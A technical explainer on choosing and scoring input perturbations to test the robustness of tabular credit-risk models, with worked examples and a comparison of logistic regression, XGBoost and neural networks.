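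Whether this counts as a failure depends on the data the model will be used on. The blurred rule is the right one for a bank whose records are equally noisy in training and in use, but a bank that trains on carelessly kept records and then checks every new application needs the true rule. Peters and colleagues note that the two rules differ only at fairly high noise rates, which natural data may not have, and their bit strings are much simpler than a table with mixed column types.

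### Why the parameter count is a poor guide

The networks' curve resembles the boosted-tree curve below the interpolation threshold, where the networks also became more sensitive as they grew because the extra parameters went into fitting more of the training data. Additional boosting rounds also fit more of the training data as long as residuals remain.

Boosted models and wider networks differ once they fit all the training labels. A boosted model's residuals are then zero, so any further trees are flat. Because boosting never revises the earlier trees, the model's sensitivity stays the same. A wider network is trained from scratch, so it may fit the same labels with a smoother function.

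Even with trees, extra parameters can reduce sensitivity if the analyst spends them differently. Suppose ten separately trained boosted models share the same trend, with volatility $t$, and each has its own spurious jumps, with volatility $v$. If the jumps are uncorrelated between models, the average of the ten predictions has volatility

$$t+\frac{v}{10}.$$

The average has ten times as many parameters as a single model and a tenth of the spurious volatility. If the analyst had instead added the same number of trees as further rounds of one model, each new spurious jump would have raised the volatility. Curth and colleagues drew the same distinction for test error.

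Depth and width can also affect sensitivity differently. In *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025) studied networks whose units fire when their accumulated input passes a threshold. They proved that wide networks of this kind with random weights usually keep the same output when about $\sqrt n$ of their $n$ yes-or-no inputs change. But they note that stacking yes-or-no functions typically makes the result more sensitive.

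In all these cases, the number of parameters indicates sensitivity only when the extra parameters fit finer detail. The link between size and sensitivity is particularly uncertain for tabular data, because the evidence that larger networks are smoother comes from images and text. An analyst working with a loan model, or with a large network pretrained on many other tables, has to perturb the inputs and measure how the predictions change.

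## How to perturb a table of predictors

The hardest part of a perturbation test is choosing the noise. Two testers who both report 5% noise can change the same income column by very different amounts, so one may find a fault that the other misses.

### The procedure

A test of several competing loan models might go like this:

1. Fit every model to the clean training data and change nothing afterwards.
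2. Choose the predictors to perturb.
3. Choose a noise distribution and a noise size for each one, using standard deviations from the training data.
4. Make several noisy copies of the test table, leaving the outcomes as they are.
5. Run every model on the same noisy copies.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at other noise sizes.

*Robustness*, a page in the user guide for PiML, a free Python toolbox for testing models, explicitly states the assumption that outcomes stay the same when the predictors are perturbed. This is reasonable for a clerk's typing error, which doesn't change whether the borrower repays, but not for a real fall in income, which could.

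The tester can leave out columns that are almost never wrong. H2O Model Validation, a similar tool described in *Settings*, never perturbs the outcome or any date column. If the bank calculates one column from others, such as debt divided by income, the tester should perturb the income and recalculate the ratio so that the columns stay consistent. Explanation methods also perturb inputs, but *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) notes that they usually examine whether a model recognizes important predictors, not how robust it is.

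Every model should get the same noisy copies because a difficult copy tends to lower all the scores together. Suppose the AUC of each of two models varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. On shared copies, the difference between the models varies by only 0.0013, compared with 0.0028 on separate copies. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), which describes a model pretrained for tabular data, applies the same principle to simulated tables. In each matched set of tables, only the noise condition differs, so differences in performance can be attributed to the noise. (That noise is part of the process that generates the data, not an error added to a finished model's inputs.)

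The number of copies needed depends on what the tester wants to know. PiML makes ten, while Prakash and colleagues made 100. An average over a large test set needs few copies, since one copy of 10,000 cases already contains 10,000 random errors per column. A measurement for a single applicant needs more. If noise carries an applicant across a jump 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that the jump won't appear in any of ten copies, and a 13% chance that it won't appear in any of 100. More copies do not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only one test set.

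### Raw noise and quantile noise

The simplest method, raw noise, adds a normally distributed error to each value:

$$\tilde x_{ij}=x_{ij}+s\,\sigma_j\,\epsilon_{ij},\qquad \epsilon_{ij}\sim N(0,1),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of predictor $j$ for case $i$, $\sigma_j$ is the predictor's standard deviation and $s$ is the noise size. At a noise size of 2%, nearly all errors are smaller than 6% of the standard deviation.

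PiML's guide describes raw noise as unsuitable for two kinds of column. It can give whole-number columns impossible values such as 1.2. In long-tailed columns, the standard deviation is unstable and a sensible noise size is hard to choose.

Quantile noise is meant to solve both problems. The tester replaces each value with its quantile, the share of cases at or below it, adds noise drawn uniformly from between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$, and then looks up the value at the new quantile. At $\lambda=0.1$, an applicant with the median income is assigned an income between the 45th and 55th percentiles.

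The two methods treat a skewed column very differently. Suppose the bank lends to small business owners, whose incomes have a median of 40,000, a mean of 55,000 and a standard deviation of 52,000. (These figures come from a lognormal distribution in which the logarithm of income has a standard deviation of 0.8.) At a nominal size of 0.1, the methods have these effects:

| Percentile | Income | Standard deviation of raw noise, as a share of income | Possible incomes after quantile noise |
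|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6,200 | 84% | lowest in the table to 11,500 |
| 10th | 14,300 | 36% | 10,700 to 17,500 |
| 50th | 40,000 | 13% | 36,200 to 44,200 |
| 90th | 111,500 | 5% | 91,700 to 149,100 |
| 99th | 257,200 | 2% | 138,800 to highest in the table |

Raw noise has a standard deviation of 5,200 at every income. A few very high earners inflate this figure, because the noise is scaled to the standard deviation of income. Raw noise would give an applicant at the 1st percentile a negative income 12% of the time, yet it barely affects the rich. Quantile noise typically changes an income at the median by 2,300 and one at the 90th percentile by about 16,000.

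Quantile noise is too strong for the highest incomes. For an applicant at the 99th percentile, 40% of the errors push the quantile above 100%. If the tester caps these at 100%, the applicant gets the highest income in the table, which would be roughly 850,000 among 10,000 applicants. A simple alternative is to add raw noise to the logarithm of income. At a noise size of 0.1, this gives every applicant a typical error of about 8%, which is more realistic if people misstate their incomes by a percentage.

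Where the data have gaps, quantile noise can also turn a modest change in rank into a large change in value. PiML's guide gives an example with ten values: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. The last 3 has quantile 0.7, and noise of 0.12 moves it to 0.82. The nearest available quantile is 0.8, which belongs to a 40, so the 3 becomes a 40.

How the tester handles ties affects how often this happens. In a large table with the same proportions and $\lambda=0.1$, noise turns nearly half of the 3s into 40s if every 3 gets the highest of its tied quantiles, but about 4% if the tester spreads the 3s over their tied quantiles.

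### Noise that follows the data

Prakash and colleagues proposed another way to add less noise where cases are crowded and more where they are sparse. They sort each predictor into buckets with equal numbers of cases, calculate the standard deviation within each bucket and smooth these figures over neighbouring buckets. If $v_q$ is the result for bucket $q$, their adaptive noise replaces $\sigma_j$ in the formula for raw noise with

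$$\tilde\sigma_q=\sigma_j\,\frac{v_q}{\min(\max_q v_q,\ \sigma_j)} .$$

For an evenly spread predictor, all the $v_q$ are similar, so the method gives about the same noise as before. For a skewed one, the noise can be very different. With twenty buckets, the business owners just above the median have incomes between 40,000 and 44,200, and $v_q$ is about 1,200. At a noise size of 0.1, the noise in their incomes has a standard deviation of about 120 instead of 5,200. With ten buckets it would be about 260, so halving the number of buckets increases the noise about as much as doubling the nominal size would.

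Shen, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation*, generated noise from a model of the whole table. They simulated credit data with 21 predictors, took logarithms of the skewed ones and compressed the table into ten components, each a weighted sum of predictors. They then trained XGBoost models to reconstruct the predictors from the components. To perturb a case, they add noise to its components, reconstruct the predictors and apply the resulting change to the original values:

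$$\tilde X=X+(\hat X_\epsilon-\hat X).$$

Here $\hat X$ is the reconstruction without noise, and $\hat X_\epsilon$ is the reconstruction with noise of size $\epsilon$ in the components. Using $\hat X_\epsilon$ directly would change the table even at $\epsilon=0$, because the reconstruction is imperfect.

The amount of noise in each column then depends on the fitted model. In the simulated data, the perturbations were about the same size at all levels of the mortgage column, but much smaller at the low end of the amount past due, which is close to zero for many borrowers. The method also preserved the correlations slightly better than quantile noise. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the correlation matrix scored 0.986 after model-based noise of size 0.1 and 0.977 after quantile noise of the same nominal size.

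This method can fail when the components lose information. If the cases lie on a circle and the tester keeps only their horizontal position, that position doesn't show whether a case is on the upper or lower half. In the credit data, the balance columns changed a lot even at small $\epsilon$. Shen and colleagues thought this might be due to correlations and too few components. Some counts of credit inquiries also became negative and had to be corrected.

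### Correlated or independent errors

Prakash and colleagues usually draw errors that have the same correlations between columns as the data. In their example, if inflation and unemployment move in opposite directions in the data, a perturbation that raises inflation should tend to lower unemployment. This keeps the perturbed cases close to the data envelope, at least when the relationships are roughly linear.

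However, correlated noise can hide a fault. If the errors in two columns have correlation $\rho$, a linear model with coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ has volatility

$$s^2\,(b_1^2+b_2^2+2\rho\,b_1b_2).$$

If a tester sets $\rho$ to the correlation between the two nearly identical income columns, it will be close to 1, and the weights $(11,-9)$ will look as safe as $(1,1)$. Model-based noise would probably hide the difference too, because a change in a shared component moves both columns together.

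Whether to add independent or correlated noise to the predictors depends on how their errors arise, not on how their values are related. If one clerk types a person's income from a payslip and another types it from a tax return, the two values are almost perfectly correlated but their errors are independent.

Prakash and colleagues consider the difference between correlated and independent noise unimportant when the noise is small, unless some predictors are highly correlated. Several predictors are highly correlated in a table of Taiwanese credit-card customers, and there correlated raw noise moved the predictions of three models 12% to 17% more than independent noise did. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), a protocol for testing language models used as judges, includes both kinds of noise for tabular inputs. Using both shows whether a model is sensitive only to the amount of noise or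 also to its direction.

### Impossible values: clipping and rounding

Adding noise can produce a negative income or an age of 140. Prakash and colleagues clip the noisy values, moving any that fall outside the observed range to its nearest end. After clipping, the noise no longer averages zero for values near the ends of the range. The lowest income in the table can only rise or stay the same, so its average error is $+0.4s$ standard deviations.

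Clipping doesn't help with columns that are mostly zeros. Suppose 80% of borrowers have nothing past due and a tree splits between zero and any positive amount. Raw noise followed by clipping gives about half of the borrowers with nothing past due a small positive amount, which moves them across the split however small the noise is. Quantile noise with $\lambda=0.1$ would move only about 1.6% of the borrowers with nothing past due, provided the tester spreads the tied zeros over their quantiles.

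For whole-number predictors, Prakash and colleagues round the noisy value to the nearest whole number. They argue that a model shouldn't be penalized for what it predicts at values that never occur. But rounding removes any error smaller than 0.5. In the bike-sharing data, 5% noise changes 15% of the recorded hours, and 2% noise changes about 3 in 10,000. A count of dependants with a standard deviation of 1 would never change at either noise level.

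Adding small noise and then rounding makes a model that relies mainly on counts look robust. Prakash and colleagues compensate by increasing the noise for whole-number columns. It might be clearer to choose the probability that a count is off by one, since a bank can compare that probability with its own records.

### Categories

A categorical predictor such as education or marital status has no natural scale. PiML redraws each case's category with a probability equal to the chosen perturbation size, and picks the new value in proportion to how common each category is. The new value can be the same as the old one, so fewer cases change than are redrawn. In the guide's example, with three categories making up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data and a probability of 30%, only about 20% of the cases change.

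Prakash and colleagues object to redrawing values at random, which they call "shuffling", for two reasons. It treats all changes as equally large, although a change from foggy to rainy weather seems smaller than one from foggy to sunny. It can also create impossible combinations, such as a Sunday that is a working day.

Their alternative measures the distance between two categories by the difference in their average outcomes, then divides by the largest such difference for that predictor. In the Taiwanese data, the outcome is default and the distances for education are as follows:

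| Education | Default rate | To graduate school | To university | To high school | To others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate school | 19.7% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| University | 23.5% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| High school | 25.6% | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| Others | 7.7% | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |

The distance $D$ between two cases is the sum of these distances over all $p$ categorical predictors. For a budget $b$, the permitted set consists of every combination of categories in the training data for which

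$$D\le b\,p .$$

The tester draws a combination of categories from those that occur in the training data, giving each combination the same chance. With a fixed probability, the drawn combination replaces the case's original categories. Otherwise, the case keeps them. This method rules out combinations that don't occur in the training data, such as a working Sunday, but a combination that occurs once is as likely to be drawn as one that occurs thousands of times.

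If education is the only categorical predictor and the budget is 20%, the only possible change is swapping university and high school. With sex and marital status included, the three predictors share an allowance of 0.6. A graduate can then move to university or high school, but sex can't change, because the two values of any binary predictor are 1 apart.

At a budget of 40%, the allowance is 1.2. Changing university to high school uses 0.12, which leaves enough to change sex as well. Changing university to graduate school uses 0.21, which leaves too little. More of the permitted combinations therefore contain high school, which would explain why a university-educated customer in the paper's demonstration moved to high school more often than to any other level. With an acceptance probability of 0.5, more than half of that customer's copies still had "university".

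The acceptance step is mainly for yes-or-no predictors. If a single one is perturbed, nothing can change until the budget reaches 100%, at which point Prakash and colleagues expect every draw to flip it. (As they define the permitted set, it also contains the original value, so only half the draws would.)

The main weakness of this method is that it defines closeness by the outcome. Students and pensioners might default equally often yet differ in almost everything else, and a model with interactions could make very different predictions for them. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their distance may not match an expert's judgment of what is close.

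Scaling each predictor separately can also give a larger distance to a pair of categories whose default rates differ less. The default rates of married and single customers differ by 2.3 percentage points, which gives a distance of 0.97, while those of university and graduate-school customers differ by 3.8 points, which gives a distance of only 0.21. This happens because the default rate hardly varies with marital status, so even a small difference is close to the maximum for that predictor. Prakash and colleagues allow weights on the predictors, which could correct this. A bank that has rechecked some of its files could instead use a count of which categories its clerks confuse.

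### How much noise

If the size of the real errors is known, for example from an audit of the bank's files, it should determine how much noise to add. Different columns may need different amounts of noise, since a bank probably knows an applicant's account balance more precisely than the income the applicant reports.

The shape of the errors also matters. ValidMind's *RobustnessDiagnosis*, the documentation of another testing tool, warns that normally distributed noise may not represent all real errors. For instance, clerks might type 98% of incomes correctly and make errors with a standard deviation of about 7,000 in the rest, which gives an overall standard deviation of about 1,000. A linear model has the same volatility under these errors as it would if every file had errors with that overall standard deviation. The volatility from an isolated jump is only about a seventh of what it would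 be with errors in every file, because far fewer applicants cross the jump.

If the tester has no estimate of the real errors, they can plot a curve over several small noise sizes, such as 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Shen and colleagues suggest sizes between 0.01 and 0.1 for their method, and Prakash and colleagues also insist on small sizes. Testing only one size can be misleading because the best model may change with the amount of noise, as it did among the ridge refits on California housing.

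*Noise-Response Calibration* also uses a fixed series of noise levels, from mild to strong, but expresses them as signal-to-noise ratios. If the signal is the predictor's variance, a noise size of 0.1 corresponds to a ratio of 100. The paper cautions that passing such a test is "conditional on the tested noise family", so it doesn't establish robustness in general.

Clipping, rounding, ties and bucket widths can all make the actual noise differ from the nominal size, so it helps to measure how much each column's values changed. H2O Model Validation has a chart, described in *Metrics*, that shows the average perturbation for each predictor.

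### The defaults in PiML

*PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that several financial institutions have adopted the toolbox, so its default settings probably shape many robustness tests in banking. The toolbox's robustness test needs only a model's predictions, works for any kind of model, and can compare up to three models at once.

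By default, PiML perturbs every predictor with raw noise of size 0.1, drawn independently for each column. With the other methods, a size of 0.1 means that quantile noise ranges over plus or minus five percentage points and that each category has a 10% chance of being redrawn.

A size of 0.1 is rather large for a test of small errors. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, half that amount doubled the error of a boosted model on California housing. In a skewed column like the business owners' incomes, the default is even larger relative to most applicants' values, as an error of 5,200 is 13% of the median income. A bank that uses PiML should at least set the size itself and check the skewed columns separately.

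### A comparison of three noise methods

Shen and colleagues tested whether the choice of perturbation method affects which model looks more robust. They fitted XGBoost models to their simulated credit data and made ten noisy copies of the test set for each method and noise size. The raw noise had the same correlations as the data. Two of the models performed similarly on the clean test set. The one with 100 trees of depth 1 had an AUC of 0.767, and the one with 100 trees of depth 2 had an AUC of 0.772.

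The depth-1 and depth-2 models did not differ significantly under raw noise. Under quantile noise and model-based noise, the depth-2 model did worse than the depth-1 model as the noise grew. Model-based noise was the most sensitive of the three methods at small noise sizes. A third model, with 300 trees of depth 5, had clearly overfitted, with an AUC of 0.979 on the training data and 0.744 on the clean test data. It did worst at every noise size under all three methods. Shen and colleagues conclude that the depth-1 model may be preferable because it loses little accuracy and is more robust to noise.

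The result is plausible, since trees of depth 2 can contain interactions, and interactions between predictors are more vulnerable to noise. But it doesn't show that quantile and model-based noise are better at finding fragile models. Shen and colleagues note that the same nominal size can produce different amounts of noise in different methods. Their quantile noise also runs from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, which is twice as wide as PiML's. In the middle of a normally distributed predictor, this is about 1.45 times the noise that the raw method adds at the same nominal size. Some of the separation between the models could therefore come from stronger noise. Plotting AUC against the measured change in the predictors, instead of the nominal size, would show how much.

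## How the results are scored and traced to their causes

Running the models on the noisy copies produces many predictions for each applicant, which the tester has to reduce to a few scores. Volatility scores and scores for performance under noise can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### The scores and an example

For volatility, Prakash and colleagues start with a single applicant. If $\tilde y_{ik}$ is the prediction for the $k$-th of $K$ perturbed copies of case $i$, the root perturbed prediction volatility is

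$$\text{rPPV}_i=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\tilde y_{ik}-\hat y_i)^2},\qquad \text{ArPPV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{rPPV}_i .$$

ArPPV is the average over all $n$ test cases. Averaging the squares without taking the root gives the volatility in the error identity, which has the same units as MSE. The tester can also record the largest change for each case, or the flip rate, which is the share of perturbed copies that would change the bank's decision.

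The tester scores performance under noise by reporting either the MSE or AUC on the noisy copies, or the absolute or percentage drop from the clean score.

Suppose a bank refuses applicants whose predicted risk is 25% or more. Two models give these predictions, in percent, for three applicants with four perturbations each:

| Applicant | Outcome | Smooth model, clean | Smooth model, noisy | Jumpy model, clean | Jumpy model, noisy |
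|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 20 | 19, 21, 19, 21 | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| B | repaid | 24 | 22, 26, 22, 26 | 10 | 10, 10, 10, 30 |
| C | defaulted | 30 | 27, 33, 27, 33 | 60 | 60, 60, 60, 40 |

The scores are as follows:

| Score | Smooth model | Jumpy model |
|---|---|---|
| rPPV of A, B and C (points) | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 10, 10 |
| ArPPV (points) | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Largest change (points) | 3 | 20 |
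| Flipped decisions | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Clean MSE | 0.1959 | 0.0575 |
| MSE under noise | 0.1963 | 0.0808 |
| Increase in MSE | 0.2% | 41% |
| AUC, clean and noisy | 1 | 1 |

The smooth model has less than a third of the jumpy model's volatility, but more than twice its error under noise. It also flips more decisions, because applicant B is so close to the bank's threshold. AUC is perfect for both models, since noise never puts A or B above C.

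Volatility accounts for only 0.0067 of the 0.0233 increase in the jumpy model's error. The rest comes from the cross term, which is positive because both jumps happened to move the prediction away from the outcome.

### What ArPPV can miss

ArPPV depends on the scale of the output. A change in predicted risk from 1% to 2% and a change from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point. On the log-odds scale, which logistic regression uses internally, the first change is 0.70 and the second is 0.04. The ranking of two models can therefore reverse when the tester switches scales.

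Prakash and colleagues recommend ArPPV mainly for comparing models, because it has no upper bound that would show whether a single value is high. (For predicted probabilities it can't exceed 1, but that limit is too far away to be useful.)

ArPPV also depends on the number of perturbations, more so for trees than for smooth models. Suppose noise carries an applicant across a five-point jump 2% of the time. The true rPPV is $5\sqrt{0.02}$, or 0.71 points. With 100 perturbations the calculated value averages about 0.64, but with ten it averages only 0.30, because most sets of ten contain no crossing. For a smooth model whose changes are normally distributed, ten perturbations give a value only 2.5% too low on average. A test with few perturbations therefore makes trees look more robust than they are. The mean of the squared changes doesn't have this bias. The largest change, by contrast, tends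 to grow as the tester adds perturbations.

The average (ArPPV) can also be low when a model's predictions are unstable for a small share of applicants. If predictions move by 20 points for 2% of applicants and not at all for the rest, ArPPV is 0.4 points, the same as if every prediction moved by 0.4. Reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles of rPPV alongside the average would distinguish these two cases.

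### Flipped decisions

*Model Tests*, part of an open-source library from the bank BBVA, turns the flip rate into a pass-or-fail test. By default, a model fails if more than 5% of its predicted classes change. According to Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, counting changed predictions requires no true labels but doesn't show whether the new predictions are correct.

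A fixed limit of 5% is hard to interpret because flips depend on how many cases are near the threshold. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, derived the relationship for small changes in a model's scores:

$$\text{flip rate}\approx g(\tau)\,E|\Delta| ,$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the density of scores at the threshold $\tau$ and $E|\Delta|$ is the average absolute change for cases there. If 3% of applicants fall within each percentage point of predicted risk around the threshold, and their predictions move by half a point on average, 1.5% of decisions flip. At a threshold where only 0.3% of applicants fall within each point, the same changes would flip 0.15%.

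Kim studied what happens when a smaller network replaces a larger one, but the calculation is the same for noise. In those experiments, smaller networks with nearly the same accuracy changed roughly 7% to 10% of the decisions about whether to accept a prediction or send the case to a person. Because cases cross the threshold in both directions, a bank could refuse the same number of applicants as before but refuse different people.

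With more than two classes, the top class's lead over the runner-up replaces the distance to a threshold. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a prediction can flip only if this lead is no larger than the change in the top class's score plus the largest change in any other score. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) examined decisions that might flip when the input was reworded, and found that flip rates calculated from the lead alone closely matched the observed rates.

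A low flip rate does not show that decisions are correct. In two of the tasks in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, 17% to 23% of decisions were stable but wrong, so no measure of instability could have detected these errors.

*Table2Image* (2024) combines flips and volatility in one score. The score is 1 if two noisy predictions for the same case lead to different classes. Otherwise it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, which for two classes equals the change in predicted risk. With a threshold of 50%, a move from 49.9% to 50.1% scores 1, while a move from 51% to 99% scores 0.48. This scoring makes sense if the bank uses only the decision, but not if it also uses the predicted risk to set the interest rate.

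### Percentage drops and worst cases

A percentage drop makes a model that was poor to begin with look more robust than it is, as in the example with three applicants. Percentage drops in AUC are also misleading because guessing already scores 0.5. A model that falls from 0.60 to 0.55 loses 8% of its AUC but half of its advantage over guessing, while one that falls from 0.90 to 0.82 loses 9% but only a fifth of its advantage. Reporting the clean and noisy scores themselves avoids the problem.

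PiML can also restrict the test to the 30% of cases where the model's error is largest without noise. Even then, performance on these cases is bound to be worse than on the full test set, so only the change in performance as the noise grows is informative. These are not necessarily the cases that noise harms most, since noise can reduce the error for an applicant by moving them off a spurious bump in the model's predictions.

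The worst cases also differ between models, so two models tested on their own worst 30% are tested on different applicants. PiML's *Resilience*, a guide to tests under changed input distributions, describes two ways to choose one set of cases for every model. One picks the cases farthest from the average of the training data. The other fits an XGBoost model, marks the 30% of test cases it predicts worst, and trains a second XGBoost model to recognise such cases. The second method may be unfair to any XGBoost model in the comparison, since it selects cases that XGBoost predicts poorly.

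If the tester picks the cases with the highest rPPV instead, some will have scored high by luck, especially if there were few perturbations. Scoring the selected cases again with fresh noise removes this bias.

### Three sources of uncertainty

PiML draws the scores from its ten noisy copies as a box plot. The height of the boxes shows how much the score varies with the noise, but not how much it would vary with other applicants. For a score that averages over cases, such as MSE, the variance from both sources is approximately

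$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{case}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{nK},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{case}}$ is the standard deviation of the average loss between cases and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation between perturbations of one case. With 1,000 cases, $\sigma_{\text{case}}=0.2$ and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}=0.05$, the scores of single noisy copies vary by about 0.0016. The choice of test cases contributes an uncertainty of 0.0063, four times as much.

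To estimate this uncertainty, the tester can resample the applicants with replacement many times, keeping all of each applicant's perturbations together, and recalculate the score each time. When comparing two models, the tester should calculate the difference between their scores in each resample, for the same reason that both models get the same noisy copies.

The third source is the fitted model. A jump that makes one XGBoost model volatile might not have appeared if the bank had trained the model on a slightly different sample. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) measures how much predictions vary between refits, without adding noise to the inputs. Miller and Blume fitted each model 100 times to simulated samples of 500 patients and compared its predictions for the same 10,000 test patients.

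Logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers were almost equally accurate, at 73.4% and 73.0%. But for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of the predictions for a given patient spanned 26 percentage points with logistic regression and 49 points with the network. With 5,000 training cases, the ranges were 8 and 15 points.

Changing only the network's random seed, with the same 500 training cases, gave a range of 14 points. This effect is less than a third as large as that of a new training sample, although Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable.

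They also counted how often two refits led to different decisions about the same patient. In data on deaths after heart attacks, the network's predictions varied a lot for high-risk patients, but these predictions were so far above the 7% decision threshold that few decisions changed.

A claim about one fitted model has to account for only the first two kinds of uncertainty. To claim that boosted trees in general are more volatile than networks on this table, the tester also has to refit both models several times and repeat the perturbation test on each fit.

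### Finding the volatile cases

A high score doesn't show what causes the volatility. Prakash and colleagues trace it as follows:

1. Select the cases with the highest rPPV, such as the top 5% or 10%.
2. Compare their predictors with those of the other cases, or fit a decision tree that predicts rPPV.
3. Perturb one suspicious predictor at a time and plot rPPV against its value.
4. Compare this plot with the model's average response to the predictor.
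5. Count how often the prediction changes direction within the range of the noise.

For the comparison in step 2, they use the population stability index (PSI), which banks normally use to check whether their customers have changed. The tester divides a predictor into $k$ bins. If bin $j$ contains a share $q_j$ of the ordinary cases and $P_j$ of the volatile ones, then

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(P_j-q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

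Suppose 40% of the volatile applicants but only 10% of the others earn between 48,000 and 53,000. With two bins, inside and outside that range, the PSI is $0.3\ln 4+0.3\ln 1.5$, or 0.54. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses a common rule of thumb that treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more as a substantial one.

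The rule can fail badly when the volatile group is small. With $k$ bins, $m$ volatile cases and $n$ others, chance alone gives an average PSI of about $(k-1)(1/m+1/n)$. For ten bins and the top 5% of 1,000 cases, this average is 0.19. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, compared daily batches from an unchanged data set with a reference sample, using ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2. Batches of 50 set off a false alarm on all 30 days, batches of 150 on about 12 days, and batches of 200 on fewer than two.

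Du Pisanie and colleagues explain how to find a suitable limit for the PSI by simulation. The tester draws $m$ cases at random using the proportions $q_j$, calculates the PSI, repeats this many times and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

Rare values can also distort the PSI, which becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one group. Prakash and colleagues got an infinite PSI for a payment-history column because a value found in 0.02% of the ordinary cases was missing from the volatile ones. The other values added up to 0.85. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single sparse bin can dominate the index even when none is empty. A bin with 10% of one group and 0.1% of the other adds 0.46, but the paper's own example, a shift from 0.1% to 0.5%, adds less than 0.01.

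Merging rare values avoids infinite results. The tester can instead use the overlap $\sum_j\min(q_j,P_j)$, which du Pisanie and colleagues propose as a more intuitive measure. It always lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.7 in the income example.

PSI examines each predictor separately, so it can miss a fragile combination such as high income with high debt. A tree fitted to rPPV can find the combination by splitting on both predictors. When predictors are correlated, PSI may be high for all of them even if only one causes the volatility, and a tree may split on the wrong one. To help with this, PiML can pick the worst cases separately within each band of a chosen predictor, so that differences in the other predictors stand out. PiML ranks cases by their errors, but the same approach would work with rPPV.

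### From a predictor to a cause

Perturbing a single predictor gives more direct evidence and can expose faults that correlated noise hides. For example, if the two income columns have weights $(11,-9)$, noise of size $s$ gives an rPPV of $11s$ when added only to the first column and $9s$ when added only to the second.

The tester then looks at the partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average response to a predictor. To calculate it at an income of $v$, the tester sets every applicant's income to $v$, leaves the other predictors alone, and averages the predictions:

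$$\text{PD}(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(v,\,x_{i,\text{other}}).$$

If rPPV is high around 50,500 and the plot has a single step there, the model may have learned the effect of the state guarantee that ends at that income. If the plot is jagged and nobody can explain the peaks, overfitting is more likely.

A flat plot doesn't rule out volatility, because changes in different applicants' predictions can cancel out. If crossing 50,500 raises predicted risk by ten points for half the applicants and lowers it by ten for the rest, the average does not change. Plotting a separate curve for each volatile applicant would show both jumps.

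Counting reversals defines jaggedness more precisely. The tester sorts an applicant's perturbed copies by income and counts how often the prediction switches between rising and falling, ignoring ties. The sequence 8%, 8%, 11%, 11%, 7% has one reversal. Prakash and colleagues expect a robust model to have at most one reversal within a small neighbourhood, and regard high rPPV without reversals as sensitivity rather than instability.

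(They describe the count as the number of changes in the second derivative, but a reversal is a change in the sign of the slope. The S-shaped curve of logistic regression changes from bending upwards to bending downwards without ever reversing.)

Counting reversals can miss a single spurious jump, which has none and so looks like a justified steep response. It can also make a correct model look unstable, because a true peak has one reversal and a true relationship with several peaks has more. The count also depends on the noise size and the number of perturbations, and it treats a reversal of 0.01 points the same as one of ten points unless the tester sets a minimum size.

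Outcomes can help decide whether a jump is real. If the model's predictions rise from 8% to 12% at some income, the tester can compare the default rates of new borrowers just below and just above it. But the tester needs about 450 borrowers on each side for a difference of four percentage points to equal two standard errors, and a narrow bump may contain only a few borrowers.

Another check is to refit the model on other samples. A real jump should reappear at about the same income, while one caused by random errors usually moves or disappears. A jump that passes both checks could still come from a temporary lending policy in the years the data cover, and only someone who knows how the bank worked then could tell.

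## What comparisons between model families have found

In 2024, Prakash and colleagues ran a perturbation test on three models of the same credit data: a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a feed-forward neural network. When they added noise to the numeric predictors, XGBoost's predictions changed the most, but XGBoost still ranked the noisy cases most accurately.

### The Taiwanese credit-card data

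The table describes credit-card customers in Taiwan in 2005, roughly 22% of whom defaulted. Its 23 predictors are the credit limit, age, sex, education, marital status, and six months of bill amounts, payment amounts and payment-status codes. Prakash and colleagues tuned each model for the best performance on a clean validation set and then perturbed every test case 100 times. With noise of size 5% in the numeric predictors, correlated in the same way as the data, they got these results:

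| Model | Training AUC | Clean test AUC | ArPPV, raw noise | ArPPV, adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
| XGBoost | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.149 |

XGBoost was the most accurate model on clean test data, but it also had the largest gap between training and test AUC (0.035, compared with 0.008 for logistic regression). A large gap often indicates overfitting, and the perturbation test was meant to check whether it mattered here. The three models ranked in the same order by volatility as by gap, and this order also held under independent noise.

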